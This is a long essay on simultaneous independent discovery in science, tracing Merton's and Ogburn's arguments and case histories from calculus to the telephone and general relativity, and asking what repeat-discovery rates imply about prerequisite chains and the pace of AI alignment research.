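# Simultaneous independent discovery as evidence of prerequisite chains in science

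## The argument from repeated discovery to chains of prerequisites

Simultaneous independent discovery, or multiple discovery, occurs when two or more people working apart make the same discovery or invention. The usual examples are calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz), evolution by natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). Scholars have collected such cases since the early nineteenth century, mainly because they seem to show something about how science advances. When two people with no contact reach the same result within a few years of each other, the likely explanation is something they had in common, most obviously the earlier results that both could draw on. On this view, a discovery becomes possible once certain other discoveries exist, and somebody soon makes it.

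Some people also argue that if every discovery requires earlier ones, science advances along chains of dependent steps, and adding scientists does little to shorten a chain. This matters in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, because people there disagree about whether the field is limited more by a lack of time or a lack of researchers.

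### Terms

A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently, whether at about the same time or years apart. A *singleton* is one that only a single person or team is known to have made, though someone else may have made it without publishing. *Independence* means that neither discoverer learned the decisive idea from the other, directly or through a third party. Working in different countries does not guarantee independence, because ideas can spread through letters or shared acquaintances.

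A *prerequisite* of a discovery is an earlier result, tool or concept without which nobody could have made it. One that only made the work easier does not count. A *prerequisite chain* is a sequence of discoveries in which each is a prerequisite of the next, and the *serial depth* of a goal is the number of steps in the longest chain leading to it.

To make a loaf of bread, a cook has to mix the dough, let it rise, bake it and let it cool, in that order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Forty people could peel forty potatoes at the same time, because no potato has to be peeled before another. A kitchen with both jobs to do has forty-four tasks but a serial depth of four. More cooks would speed up the peeling a great deal but the bread hardly at all. A goal can therefore depend on many things and still have a short chain of prerequisites, which is easy to forget when the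 goal is scientific.

### From Bacon to a list of 148 cases

Nobody can say who first had the idea that discoveries come when their time is ripe. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) found its main ingredients in Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, and named Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among the many people who had stated it since. He took this as confirmation that ideas are discovered independently more than once, but the list is weak evidence because some of these writers could have read others. His reading is also in tension with his complaint in the same pages that people kept restating the idea and hardly anyone built on it.

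Merton dates social science's acceptance of the idea from two publications. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber discussed multiples in part of a 1917 paper called "The Superorganic", his word for culture as something beyond the individuals who carry it. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Nearly every later author cites this list. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and that it does not then depend on any single inventor. They added that nobody can know such inventions in advance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to forecast with the theory, because it suggests that people recognise the preconditions of an invention only after somebody has made it.

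Kevin Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, describes how the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel discovery they could find between 1420 and 1901. The steamboat had five claimants, and at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas put their conclusion as a question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

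The railroad and the electric motor are both prerequisites of the electric railroad, but neither is a prerequisite of the other, so different people could develop them side by side. The example is strong evidence that an invention follows soon after its last missing component arrives, but it is not evidence that the components had to arrive one after another. The list also can't show what share of discoveries are multiples, because its compilers searched for multiples and left out singletons.

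Ogburn (1923) described invention as a process of accumulation. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, he argued that the size of the existing material culture helps determine how often and how fast new inventions appear, and that growth resembles compound interest more than a straight line. He also described growth as coming in jumps, with quieter periods between them. A larger stock of inventions offers more things to combine. Unlike the idea of a chain, accumulation suggests that progress will speed up as the stock grows, with many new inventions possible at any one time. Later readers have tended to treat the two ideas as one under the word "prerequisites".

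### Merton's inversion

Ogburn and Thomas had shown that many multiples exist, but not that they are the normal case. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) hypothesised that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog essay on his work). On this account, the singleton needs a special explanation. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), reposting the writer Brian Potter, gives the number of cases Merton gathered as 261. The figure 264 also circulates, but the difference is too small to affect his conclusions.

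Merton favoured the explanation that most singletons would have been multiples if the other researchers working towards the same result had not stopped when one of them published. As part of his evidence, he pointed out that scientists hide their early work from rivals, rush papers into print to establish a claim, and fight over who came first. In a sample of eminent American scientists that he cites, respondents named rivalry as the spur to their work more often than anything except curiosity. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber also identified more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although his biographer Ernest Jones had written that such questions never interested him. Writing in the *London Review of Books*, the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among Merton's more plausible arguments the claim that scientists worry about priority because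 someone else really would have made the discovery.

Secrecy and premature papers are solid evidence that scientists fear rivals, but they don't reliably indicate how often rivals exist. Merton himself, in the 1963 paper, traced both to a reward system with an unhealthy emphasis on originality. When the first person to publish takes nearly all the credit, a scientist has good reason to hurry even if the chance of a rival is one in ten.

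Abandoned work bears on the question more directly. A researcher who learns that someone else has published the same result may well drop the project, leaving one discoverer on record where there were nearly two. This experience was familiar enough in the 1950s that the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, an American organisation for improving communication among scientists, tried as one of its functions to spare scientists the distress of learning that someone else had already done the work when they had a manuscript ready to send. Each such manuscript is a second discovery or something close to it. An unfinished project is weaker evidence, since the researcher might never have solved the problem.

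Merton also cited Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century natural philosopher, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death. Later scientists made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. Merton also thought the theory could accommodate genius, although its critics had assumed it could not. He observed that great scientists are repeatedly involved in multiples, each time with different co-discoverers. He concluded that one genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, each of whom would eventually have made some of the genius's discoveries. On this view, other scientists could replace a genius, but it would take many of them and perhaps more time.

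### Whether anyone could refute a forestalled multiple

A thesis that can fit every possible finding is suspect. If a historian finds a rival discoverer, the case counts as a multiple, but if the historian finds none, a defender of Merton can reply that the rivals gave up early and left no papers, or that they would have come along later. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an online essay by Kelly, states that convincingly proving an invention was inevitable would require rerunning history more than once and getting the same result each time. Disproof faces the same obstacle, since nobody can remove Darwin from 1859 and see what happens.

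Multiple independent discoveries are the closest thing we have to rerunning history. Kelly cites Robert Friedel and Paul Israel, who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and it is hard to believe that electric light depended on any one of them. But those inventors shared a scientific literature and had overlapping markets, so they are much weaker evidence than 23 separate histories would be. The evidence also comes from inventions that more than one person made, whereas the disputed cases are inventions made only once.

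Cavendish's unpublished work suggests a better test. When a discovery goes unpublished, the rest of science carries on roughly as if it had never been made, so a historian can see whether anyone else makes it. A fair test would take every sound result in a set of unpublished notebooks and count those that other people had reached before the notebooks came to light. Starting with famous rediscoveries would bias the count, because an unpublished result that nobody made again is likely to remain unknown. If nobody had reached most of the results before the notebooks came to light, that would be strong evidence against Merton's thesis.

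To be testable, the universal thesis would also need a deadline. Merton wrote that the discoveries of a genius, had they remained unknown, would "eventually" be rediscovered, and no observation can contradict a prediction with no time limit. The claim that someone else would have made a discovery within ten years can be tested, because a historian can look at how far other people working on the problem had come and might find that nobody was close. The length of the delay also determines how much individuals matter in practice. They matter little if removing one discoverer delays a result by two years and a great deal if it delays it by fifty, though the discovery is a multiple "in principle" in both cases. The universal thesis is best treated as a way of looking at the history of science, and the version with a deadline as the hypothesis worth testing.

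### The argument as four claims

The road from Newton and Leibniz to a judgement about AI alignment runs through four separate claims.

1. Multiples are common.
2. Multiples occur because the prerequisites of a discovery are in place.
3. Prerequisites form long chains, so extra researchers mainly speed up the step now within reach.
4. Alignment research is like this.

Each of these claims can be false even if the one before it is true, and the doubts compound. Someone who gives the first claim an 80% chance of being true, and each later claim an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

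In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy describes the usual argument from repeated discovery to prerequisites. Lists of multiples are meant to show that once an idea is "close" to existing knowledge, several people are likely to have it at the same time. But multiples could be common for other reasons. If enough people make enough attempts, some will coincide by luck, and an idea may have passed between two discoverers whom historians believe to be independent. The phrase "existing knowledge" also leaves unclear what makes the discovery likely. Brooke notes that some philosophers credit the accumulated data, from which the discovery follows as an almost irresistible inference, while others see the influence of social and economic conditions.

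Merton's own statement of the second claim had two conditions, and the popular version keeps only the first. He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the prerequisite knowledge and tools accumulate and when "an appreciable number of investigators" turn their attention to the problem. He added that the inevitability holds only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, he pointed out, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists of what ability it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If the number falls far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

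His view therefore differs somewhat from the third claim. Merton was arguing against funders who wanted to save money by allowing only one team, or very few, to work on each problem. He granted that duplication might be wasteful for routine problems. For basic ones, he thought two or three teams, or more, could be well worth funding because they raise the chance that someone succeeds and that other scientists notice the result. A published finding can go unread for decades, and later discoveries can't build on it until someone reads it. He wanted to find the best amount of redundancy, beyond which another team adds almost nothing to the odds, but admitted that he had barely formulated the problem. All of this is compatible with long chains of prerequisites, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere. A multiple shows at most that the prerequisites of one discovery were in place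 by a certain date. It doesn't show whether two steps or two hundred came before, or whether those steps were unavoidably slow or took long because few people were looking.

The fourth claim can fail even if the other three are true of physics and chemistry. Fields differ in how far people can divide the work, and alignment might consist largely of problems that separate teams can work on at the same time. It might also have a long chain of prerequisites that researchers have mostly completed, or one whose next step has to come from outside the field. The answer depends on the particular problems that alignment researchers face, and we can't learn about those from the history of steamboats and electric railroads.

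## Calculus, natural selection and the telephone, step by step

A list like Ogburn and Thomas's gives little more than names and dates for each discovery, which is enough to count multiples but not to explain why two people reached the same result. To judge whether shared prerequisites are the reason, we need to know which earlier results the discovery needed, when the last of them appeared, when each person had the idea, what contact they had, how similar their results were, and how many years apart those results came. Historians have studied calculus, natural selection and the telephone closely enough to answer most of these questions. Mendel's laws of inheritance and Einstein's general relativity are useful contrasts, because almost nobody noticed Mendel's work when he published it, and Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert wrote to each other while they were both working on the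 theory.

### Calculus

Calculus is used to find how steep a curve is at a given point and how much area lies beneath it. Its central result, the fundamental theorem, is that these two operations undo each other. Mathematicians could partly solve both problems long before Newton. MacTutor's *A history of the calculus*, from the University of St Andrews, describes how Archimedes found the area of a segment of a parabola around 225 BC by filling it with ever smaller triangles.

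Most of what Newton and Leibniz needed dates from a much shorter period. In 1635 Bonaventura Cavalieri published a method that treated an area as a sum of infinitely many lines. Pierre de Fermat found the highest and lowest points of a curve by looking for places where the tangent is level. This is so close to the modern method that Joseph-Louis Lagrange later considered him the inventor of calculus. In 1637 René Descartes published his analytic geometry, which describes curves by equations, so one piece of algebra can cover a whole family of curves. John Wallis worked out areas by extending patterns in series of numbers (1656), and Jan Hudde's rule for finding tangents directly from an equation was published in 1659. MacTutor names Descartes's method and Hudde's rule as important influences on Newton.

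Isaac Barrow, who taught at Cambridge while Newton was there, came closest to the full theory. In *Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus* (2011), the physicist Michael Nauenberg sets out the proof Barrow published in 1670. Barrow took one curve and drew a second, whose height at each point equals the area under the first curve up to that point. He then proved that the tangent to the second curve meets the axis at a horizontal distance equal to the second curve's height divided by the first's. Suppose the first curve is the line $y = 2x$. At $x = 3$ its height is 6 and the area beneath it is 9, so the second curve has a height of 9 and its tangent meets the axis $9/6 = 1.5$ units back. The tangent rises 9 units over those 1.5 units, so its slope is 6, the height of the first curve. In modern notation, if $z$ is the area under a curve of height $y$, then $dz/dx = y$.

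According to MacTutor, Barrow never explicitly stated the fundamental theorem of calculus, but Nauenberg considers Barrow's proof rigorous even by modern standards. James Gregory had published a similar geometrical proof in 1668, and Nauenberg cites evidence that Barrow's manuscript was almost finished when Gregory's book reached him. Barrow and Gregory therefore probably discovered the theorem independently, before Newton or Leibniz had published anything about it.

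According to MacTutor, a tract Newton wrote in October 1666 contains the first clear statement of the theorem. He wrote fuller accounts in 1669 and 1671, but they were available only in manuscript until 1711 and 1736, respectively. MacTutor attributes part of the delay to the bankruptcy of Barrow's publisher, which made other publishers wary of mathematics. According to *The Birth of Calculus* (2012), Leibniz wrote down the first notions of his calculus between 25 and 29 October 1675, while thinking about a theorem of Blaise Pascal's. This was nine years after Newton's tract, but Leibniz published first, in 1684.

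The two men reached the same rules from different starting points. Newton thought of quantities as flowing in time and called their speeds fluxions. In the example above, he would have said that the area grows at a rate equal to the height of the curve multiplied by the speed of $x$. Leibniz thought in sums and differences. He would have cut the area into infinitely thin strips of height $y$ and width $dx$, added them up, and noticed that each running total exceeds the previous one by a single strip, so that $dz = y\,dx$. Newton marked a fluxion with a dot over a letter, while Leibniz wrote $dx$ and $\int$, as mathematicians still do. Anyone who knows both systems can translate results between them. Whether the two systems count as one discovery depends on whether we care more about the rules or the reasoning behind them.

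Contact between Newton and Leibniz is the weak point in the case for independent discovery. Leibniz visited London in 1673, and on a second visit in 1676 the mathematician John Collins showed him Newton's paper of 1669 without Newton's knowledge, as *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute* describes. Leibniz had written his first notes on calculus about a year before the second visit, so he can't have got the idea then. Suspicion has to rest on earlier leaks. In May 1675, somebody sent a copy of a Newton manuscript to Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who worked with Leibniz around that time. Leibniz's critics also accuse him of altering the dates on some of his papers. Most historians still accept that he worked independently of Newton. I think they are right, mainly because in his notes he built up the theory from sums and differences of number sequences, which Newton did not do.

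Leibniz's independence from Barrow is harder to establish. He bought Barrow's book in 1673 and later insisted that it had not helped him. Marginal notes in his copy indicate that he read it sometime between 1674 and 1676, and Nauenberg shows that a proof Leibniz published in 1693 closely resembles Barrow's. The resemblance is good evidence that Leibniz drew on Barrow for that proof, but poor evidence that he was already doing so in 1675. Two historians who studied Leibniz's early manuscripts, Dietrich Mahnke and Joseph Hofmann, concluded that he made his discoveries without Barrow. A third, J. M. Child, very much doubted that Leibniz, or even Newton, would have invented the analytic calculus and completed it in their lifetimes if Leibniz had never seen Barrow's work.

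If Child was right, Newton and Leibniz still worked independently of each other, but they shared a teacher as well as a stock of published results. Barrow's book can't have been a prerequisite, since Newton's tract is four years older. The algebra of Descartes and Hudde is a better candidate. Barrow and Gregory proved the theorem by geometry, but general rules for calculating with equations required a way to describe curves by equations. The case supports the claim that calculus became possible around 1660. It gives less support to a chain of prerequisites, because methods for tangents and areas developed side by side, with Fermat contributing to both.

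### Natural selection

According to the theory of natural selection, living things produce more young than can survive, the young differ slightly from one another, and those with differences that help them survive tend to pass those differences on. Over many generations a variety can become a new species. Histories of the theory usually mention the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that human populations tend to outgrow their food supply, and the geologist Charles Lyell, whose *Principles of Geology* (1830–33) explained the Earth's surface by slow, ordinary causes acting over immense periods. They also mention that Darwin, on the voyage of the *Beagle* (1831–36), and Wallace, in South America and the Malay Archipelago, both saw that closely related species tend to live near one another.

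Darwin had the idea of natural selection in September 1838, when he read Malthus. He did not publish it then, but he left written evidence of it. In their covering letter to the joint paper of 1858, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, his friends Hooker and Lyell dated his manuscript sketch to 1839 and a copy to 1844, when Hooker, a botanist, read it. They also included part of Darwin's 1857 letter to the American botanist Asa Gray, to show that his views had not changed.

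Wallace had the idea more than nineteen years after Darwin. A note in Darwin and Wallace's *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties* records that he wrote his essay on the island of Ternate in February 1858 and posted it to Darwin, asking him to forward it to Lyell if he thought it sufficiently novel and interesting. Wallace later recalled that he too had been thinking of Malthus. Hooker and Lyell had extracts from both men's writings read to the Linnean Society on 1 July 1858, and the society printed them together in August.

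Darwin and Wallace were already corresponding. In 1857 Darwin told Wallace that he had been working for twenty years on how species and varieties differ, but did not explain his answer. Wallace therefore knew that a respected naturalist thought the problem worth two decades of work, which was encouraging but did not give him the decisive idea. A more serious accusation is that Darwin kept Wallace's essay for a fortnight while he revised his own theory. Darwin said the essay arrived on 18 June 1858, but another letter from Wallace, apparently sent by the same steamer, reached England on 3 June. Van Wyhe and Rookmaaker (2012), in *A new theory to explain the receipt of Wallace's Ternate Essay*, traced the mail connections and concluded that the essay left on a later steamer and arrived when Darwin said it did. Their conclusion bears more on Darwin's honesty than on the independence of the main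 idea, since Hooker had read Darwin's theory fourteen years earlier.

Darwin and Wallace reached very similar results. Wallace was being generous when he said that during Darwin's lifetime there was "absolutely no difference whatever" between their views (quoted in *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics*), because from 1869 he denied that natural selection alone could explain the human mind. Their arguments also differed from the start. Darwin relied on what breeders do with pigeons and cattle, whereas Wallace opened his essay by arguing that we can learn little about wild animals from domestic ones. The theory therefore did not require the breeding evidence that Darwin spent years collecting.

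Malthus looks more secure as a prerequisite, since both Darwin and Wallace credited him. But others had stated the principle of natural selection before them. The Wallace Memorial Fund, which promotes Wallace's legacy, lists the Scottish geologist James Hutton in 1794, William Charles Wells in 1818 and Patrick Matthew in 1831. Wells applied the principle to human races. When Darwin learned of this, he joked that "poor old Patrick Matthew" could no longer call himself the discoverer of natural selection on his title pages, according to a letter quoted on the blog Histories of Ecology (2016). Matthew had stated the principle in scattered passages of an appendix to a book on timber for ships. Darwin conceded that Matthew's view was precisely the one he and Wallace had published, though Landow, on the Victorian Web, thinks Darwin gave Matthew more credit than he deserved.

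Hutton wrote four years before Malthus published, so Malthus was not a prerequisite for the basic principle of natural selection, though his work may have led Darwin and Wallace to think of it. The great age of the Earth is a more plausible prerequisite, because Hutton had argued for it himself and Lyell later built on his work.

A defender of the usual account could fairly reply that Hutton and Wells explained only how races form within a species, and that a few paragraphs in an appendix are not a theory of the origin of species. Both the number of discoverers and the prerequisites therefore depend on how the discovery is described. At least five people discovered the bare principle over 64 years, with little more than observation and an idea of deep time, while at most two arrived at the well-supported theory, which needed the evidence from islands and continents. Even the joint paper persuaded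 few people, and the Linnean Society's president remarked the next year that 1858 had brought no revolutionary discoveries. It took the *Origin of Species*, which Darwin wrote alone, to change minds.

### The telephone

The physics behind the telephone was known decades before anyone patented one. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a magnetic needle, and in 1831 Michael Faraday found that a moving magnet produces a current in a coil. Together, these effects are enough for a simple telephone. A voice shakes a piece of iron near a magnetised coil, the coil sends a varying current down a wire, and the current shakes another piece of iron at the far end.

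Several people tried to send sound by wire before Bell and Gray. Charles Bourseul described a device in print in 1854, Antonio Meucci built voice apparatus from about 1849, and in 1861 Philipp Reis, a German schoolteacher, demonstrated the instrument that gave the telephone its name. In Reis's device, a vibrating membrane opened and closed an electrical contact, switching the current on and off. Such a current can carry the pitch of a sound but loses most of the detail that distinguishes one vowel from another. The device transmitted speech only when the contact was adjusted so delicately that it never quite opened, and Reis could not achieve this reliably. He lacked a current that rises and falls continuously with air pressure.

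Bell and Gray both came to the telephone through work on the harmonic telegraph, which was meant to send several messages along one wire at once, each at its own musical pitch. Telegraph companies could save a lot of money on wire this way, so the work attracted inventors and investors. Both men also learned from it how to turn tones into currents and back. Bell was thinking about a continuously varying current in 1874. In June 1875 his assistant Thomas Watson plucked a stuck reed on one instrument and Bell heard its tone from another, which convinced him that the method would work. Gray had experimented with liquid transmitters for about two years before he described one for speech in early 1876.

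On 14 February 1876 Bell's lawyer filed a patent application in Washington and Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor expected to complete an invention and apply for a patent. Gray's caveat described a needle fixed to a diaphragm and dipping into slightly acidic water. When a voice moves the diaphragm, the distance the current travels through the water changes, and so does the resistance $R$. The current, $I = V/R$, therefore varies with the voice. Bell received his patent on 7 March. Three days later he spoke the first intelligible sentence over a wire to Watson, using a liquid transmitter much like Gray's.

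Bell's application also contained a passage on varying the resistance of a circuit, with a liquid as an example. His critics believe that he or his lawyer added it after learning the caveat's contents. In 1886 Zenas Wilber, the patent examiner who handled both filings, swore that he had shown Bell the caveat. Bell denied it under oath, and Wilber had sworn to a different story the year before, so his testimony is weak evidence on its own. The US Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888 by four votes to three. The three dissenters thought that a Pennsylvania mechanic called Daniel Drawbaugh had invented the telephone first.

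Even if the critics are right, Bell stole only part of the telephone. In the summer of 1875 he had built an electromagnetic instrument that carried the sound of a voice, though not its words, and he went on to demonstrate and sell electromagnetic telephones. Bell and Gray therefore very likely arrived independently at the general idea of a continuously varying current, but perhaps not at the liquid transmitter. The famous coincidence of their filing dates is also doubtful evidence of independent discovery. Some of Bell's critics suspect that his lawyer hurried to the patent office because he had heard that Gray's filing was coming, in which case the matching dates are a sign of contact.

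The long wait before the telephone matters more to the argument about prerequisites than the coincidence does. In 1876, Faraday's result was 45 years old and Reis's demonstration was 15. The telegraph business seems to have supplied something else that was needed, namely people with money and equipment who were working on related problems. This fits Merton's condition that a discovery becomes likely when enough investigators turn to it, but it fits poorly with the popular version of his thesis, in which the components alone are enough.

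### Mendel's laws

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, crossed varieties of peas and counted their offspring. He proposed that a plant carries two factors for each trait and passes on one of them at random. If A stands for the dominant factor and a for the recessive one, crossing two Aa plants gives AA, Aa, aA and aa in equal numbers on average, so three plants in four show the dominant trait. The work required hand pollination, simple arithmetic and patience, but no knowledge of chromosomes, whose role in heredity biologists established only in 1902–03, as *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* notes.

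Mendel published his paper in 1866. Over the next 34 years a few authors mentioned it, but nobody grasped its importance. Carl von Nägeli, the professor of botany in Munich, was as well placed as anyone to understand it. Mendel wrote to him in detail for seven years and sent him seeds and instructions, but according to *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics*, Nägeli failed to repeat the experiments. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* lists competing explanations for the neglect, including the journal's small circulation, the excitement over Darwin, and Mendel's promotion to abbot, which ended his research.

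Then, in 1900, three botanists reported similar results: the Dutchman Hugo de Vries, the German Carl Correns and the Austrian Erich von Tschermak. Their rediscoveries are less independent than they look, which makes them weaker evidence that the time was ripe. *Johann Gregor Mendel* describes how each went to great lengths to show that he had read Mendel only after finishing his own experiments, and casts doubt on de Vries's account. *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth* reports that Correns had come across Mendel's paper in 1896. Tschermak's claim is so disputed that some histories leave him out. Correns also wrote up his work after reading de Vries, so the timing was not independent either.

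Mendel's case separates what a scientist needs to make a discovery from what other scientists need to appreciate it. Everything Mendel used was available by 1865, so if the chain argument is right, there must be some reason why nobody is known to have repeated his result for three decades. Perhaps very few botanists were counting the offspring of hybrids, or perhaps the question didn't seem important until biologists knew more about cells and fertilisation. There isn't enough historical evidence to decide between these explanations.

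### General relativity

General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Its field equations relate curvature to matter and energy:

$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}g_{\mu\nu}R = \kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side describes the curvature, $T_{\mu\nu}$ describes the matter and energy, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Hilbert presented a paper on the subject in Göttingen on 20 November 1915, and Einstein presented these equations (in an equivalent form) in Berlin five days later. For decades historians treated this as a multiple, with Hilbert slightly ahead.

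Einstein and Hilbert were in close contact while they worked. The historian Tilman Sauer (1998) describes in *The Relativity of Discovery* how Einstein gave six lectures on his unfinished theory in Göttingen that summer. In the autumn Hilbert realised he could combine Einstein's theory of gravity with a theory of matter by the physicist Gustav Mie, and derive both sets of equations from one mathematical function. In November Einstein sent Hilbert news of his progress, including the proofs of a new paper. Hilbert was alarmed that Einstein was getting close to what he considered his own insight, and he sent his manuscript to the printer on 19 November, a day before he presented it.

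In 1997 Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel pointed out that printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December 1915, do not contain the explicit field equations. Hilbert added them after reading Einstein's paper, according to *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023). Somebody has cut a piece out of the proofs, so there is some room for argument about what they originally contained. *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) reports Stachel's view that the missing piece is at most a third of a page and that the evidence is against it having contained the final equations. Sauer thinks it probably specified the function from which the equations can be calculated. On his reading, Hilbert had the equations in principle but hadn't worked them out, and Einstein certainly did not take his last step from Hilbert's paper.

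Whoever is right about the missing lines, Hilbert started from Einstein's ideas that the geometry of space and time represents gravity and that the laws should hold in every system of coordinates. A second person could reach the last step after a few months' work, but the episode is no evidence that anyone else would have taken the earlier steps. It does contain a sequence in which each result built on the one before. Einstein's special relativity (1905) led to Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional geometry (1908), which Einstein and Marcel Grossmann used in their incomplete theory of 1913, and the equations of 1915 repaired that theory. We can't tell from this one history whether physicists could have reached those equations another way.

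### Dates and gaps

| Discovery | Latest major earlier result | First person to have the idea | Second person to have the idea | Gap between ideas | Publication or filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Hudde's rule, 1659 | Newton, by October 1666 | Leibniz, October 1675 | 9 years | Leibniz 1684; Newton 1704, with parts in 1693 |
| Natural selection | Lyell's *Principles*, 1830–33 | Darwin, September 1838 | Wallace, February 1858 | 19 years | Both August 1858 |
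| Telephone | Reis's device, 1861 | Bell, 1874–75 | Gray, by February 1876 | Under 2 years | Both 14 February 1876 |
| Mendel's laws | Studies of plant hybrids, 1840s | Mendel, by 1865 | De Vries and Correns, by 1900 | Up to 35 years | Mendel 1866; the others 1900 |
| Field equations of general relativity | Einstein and Grossmann's theory, 1913 | Einstein, November 1915 | Hilbert, between November 1915 and March 1916 | Days to months | Einstein December 1915; Hilbert March 1916 |

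The row for natural selection leaves out Hutton, Wells and Matthew. Including them would stretch the gap to 64 years.

Calculus and natural selection are the best-known examples of simultaneous discovery, yet in each the second person had the idea roughly ten or twenty years after the first. They seem simultaneous partly because Newton and Darwin published so late. With earlier publication, Leibniz and Wallace would have read about the ideas instead of discovering them independently. If Newton had printed his 1669 paper, Leibniz could have bought it in London in 1673 along with Barrow's book. Wallace would very probably have read Darwin's 1844 essay before sailing for the Amazon in 1848 if Darwin had published it when he wrote it.

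Long gaps between independent discoverers can therefore occur only when the first one keeps quiet or nobody listens, so the short gaps in lists of multiples are weak evidence of how long a second discovery would normally take. Cases with long delays in disclosure are better evidence. They suggest that a second discovery takes a decade or more, although we know about these cases only because someone eventually made one. With more people searching, it might have come sooner.

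The time between the last prerequisite and the first discovery is even harder to pin down, because historians choose the last prerequisite in hindsight. The telephone took about 14 years counting from Reis, more than 40 counting from Faraday, and almost no time counting from the harmonic telegraph of the 1870s. Anyone free to pick the starting point can make nearly any invention look prompt or overdue. The only protection is to check, for each supposed prerequisite, whether someone made the discovery without it, as Hutton arrived at natural selection without Malthus.

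## How often discoveries are made more than once

Calculus, natural selection and the telephone are famous partly because more than one person came up with them, so they can't show how often that happens. The claim that multiples are common is about the *repeat rate*, the share of discoveries in a defined population that are multiples. To calculate it, we need both the number of multiples and the total number of discoveries in that population.

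Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's count discoveries made more than once but not the total number of discoveries, so even a much longer list would not show what share were repeated. The psychologist Dean Simonton compiled the largest list, with 1,434 cases dated between 1350 and 1990. According to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, this took him a decade of manual searching. If people made 10,000 discoveries of similar importance over those centuries, his cases are 14% of the total. If they made a million, his cases are 0.14%.

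Lists of multiple discoveries in mathematics also don't show how common they are. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, collects dozens of cases, some of them very convincing. For example, the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers, were published in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty also quotes the graph theorist Frank Harary, who thought independent discovery "probably more the rule than the exception" in a field growing as fast as his. Harary's evidence was about a dozen cases, too few to support that claim given how many theorems graph theorists had proved.

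### Estimates from scientific papers

Surveys of scientists can help estimate how often another scientist publishes a project's discovery first. In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He asked whether another scientist had ever published a discovery before they could, and 63% said this had happened at least once, 16% more than once. These figures cover whole careers, which include many projects, so Clancy's review of the evidence starts instead from the 1.2% of respondents who said it had already happened with their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, and the risk is the same throughout, about 2.5% of projects end this way.

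The two sets of answers are roughly consistent, since a scientist with a 2.5% risk on each project would need about forty projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one. According to the abstract of Hagstrom's article, *Competition in Science* (1974), about a third of scientists were concerned about losing their current work to a rival. That is more than ten times the estimated risk, which confirms that scientists' fear of rivals is a poor guide to how many rivals they have.

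The survey's main weakness is that respondents judged for themselves whether a rival's result was the same as theirs. They may have counted partial overlaps or missed papers they had not read. Anyone who had abandoned a project after a rival published first would not have described it as current work, so the 1.2% is too low.

Hill and Stein (2020) used records from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, instead of relying on memory. Journals usually require these researchers to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. The deposits therefore show when two teams had solved the same structure before either could read the other's paper. Clancy reports that this happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The archive contains nearly every structure in the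 field, so this is the best denominator anyone has found. But "the same structure" here includes closely related proteins, and teams that gave up before finishing left no deposit. Structural biology is also unusual because everyone can see which proteins remain unsolved. In fields where finding the question is a large part of the work, two teams may be less likely to make the same discovery.

Painter and colleagues (2020) compiled the technical terms used in evolutionary medicine papers from 1991 to 2006, then searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for new ones. A new term usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another discipline. Of the 3,488 new terms that were used again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced. This probably overstates the rate of repeat discovery, because one author could have introduced a term in two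 papers, or two authors could have picked it up at the same conference. Clancy guesses that the true figure is closer to 2–3%.

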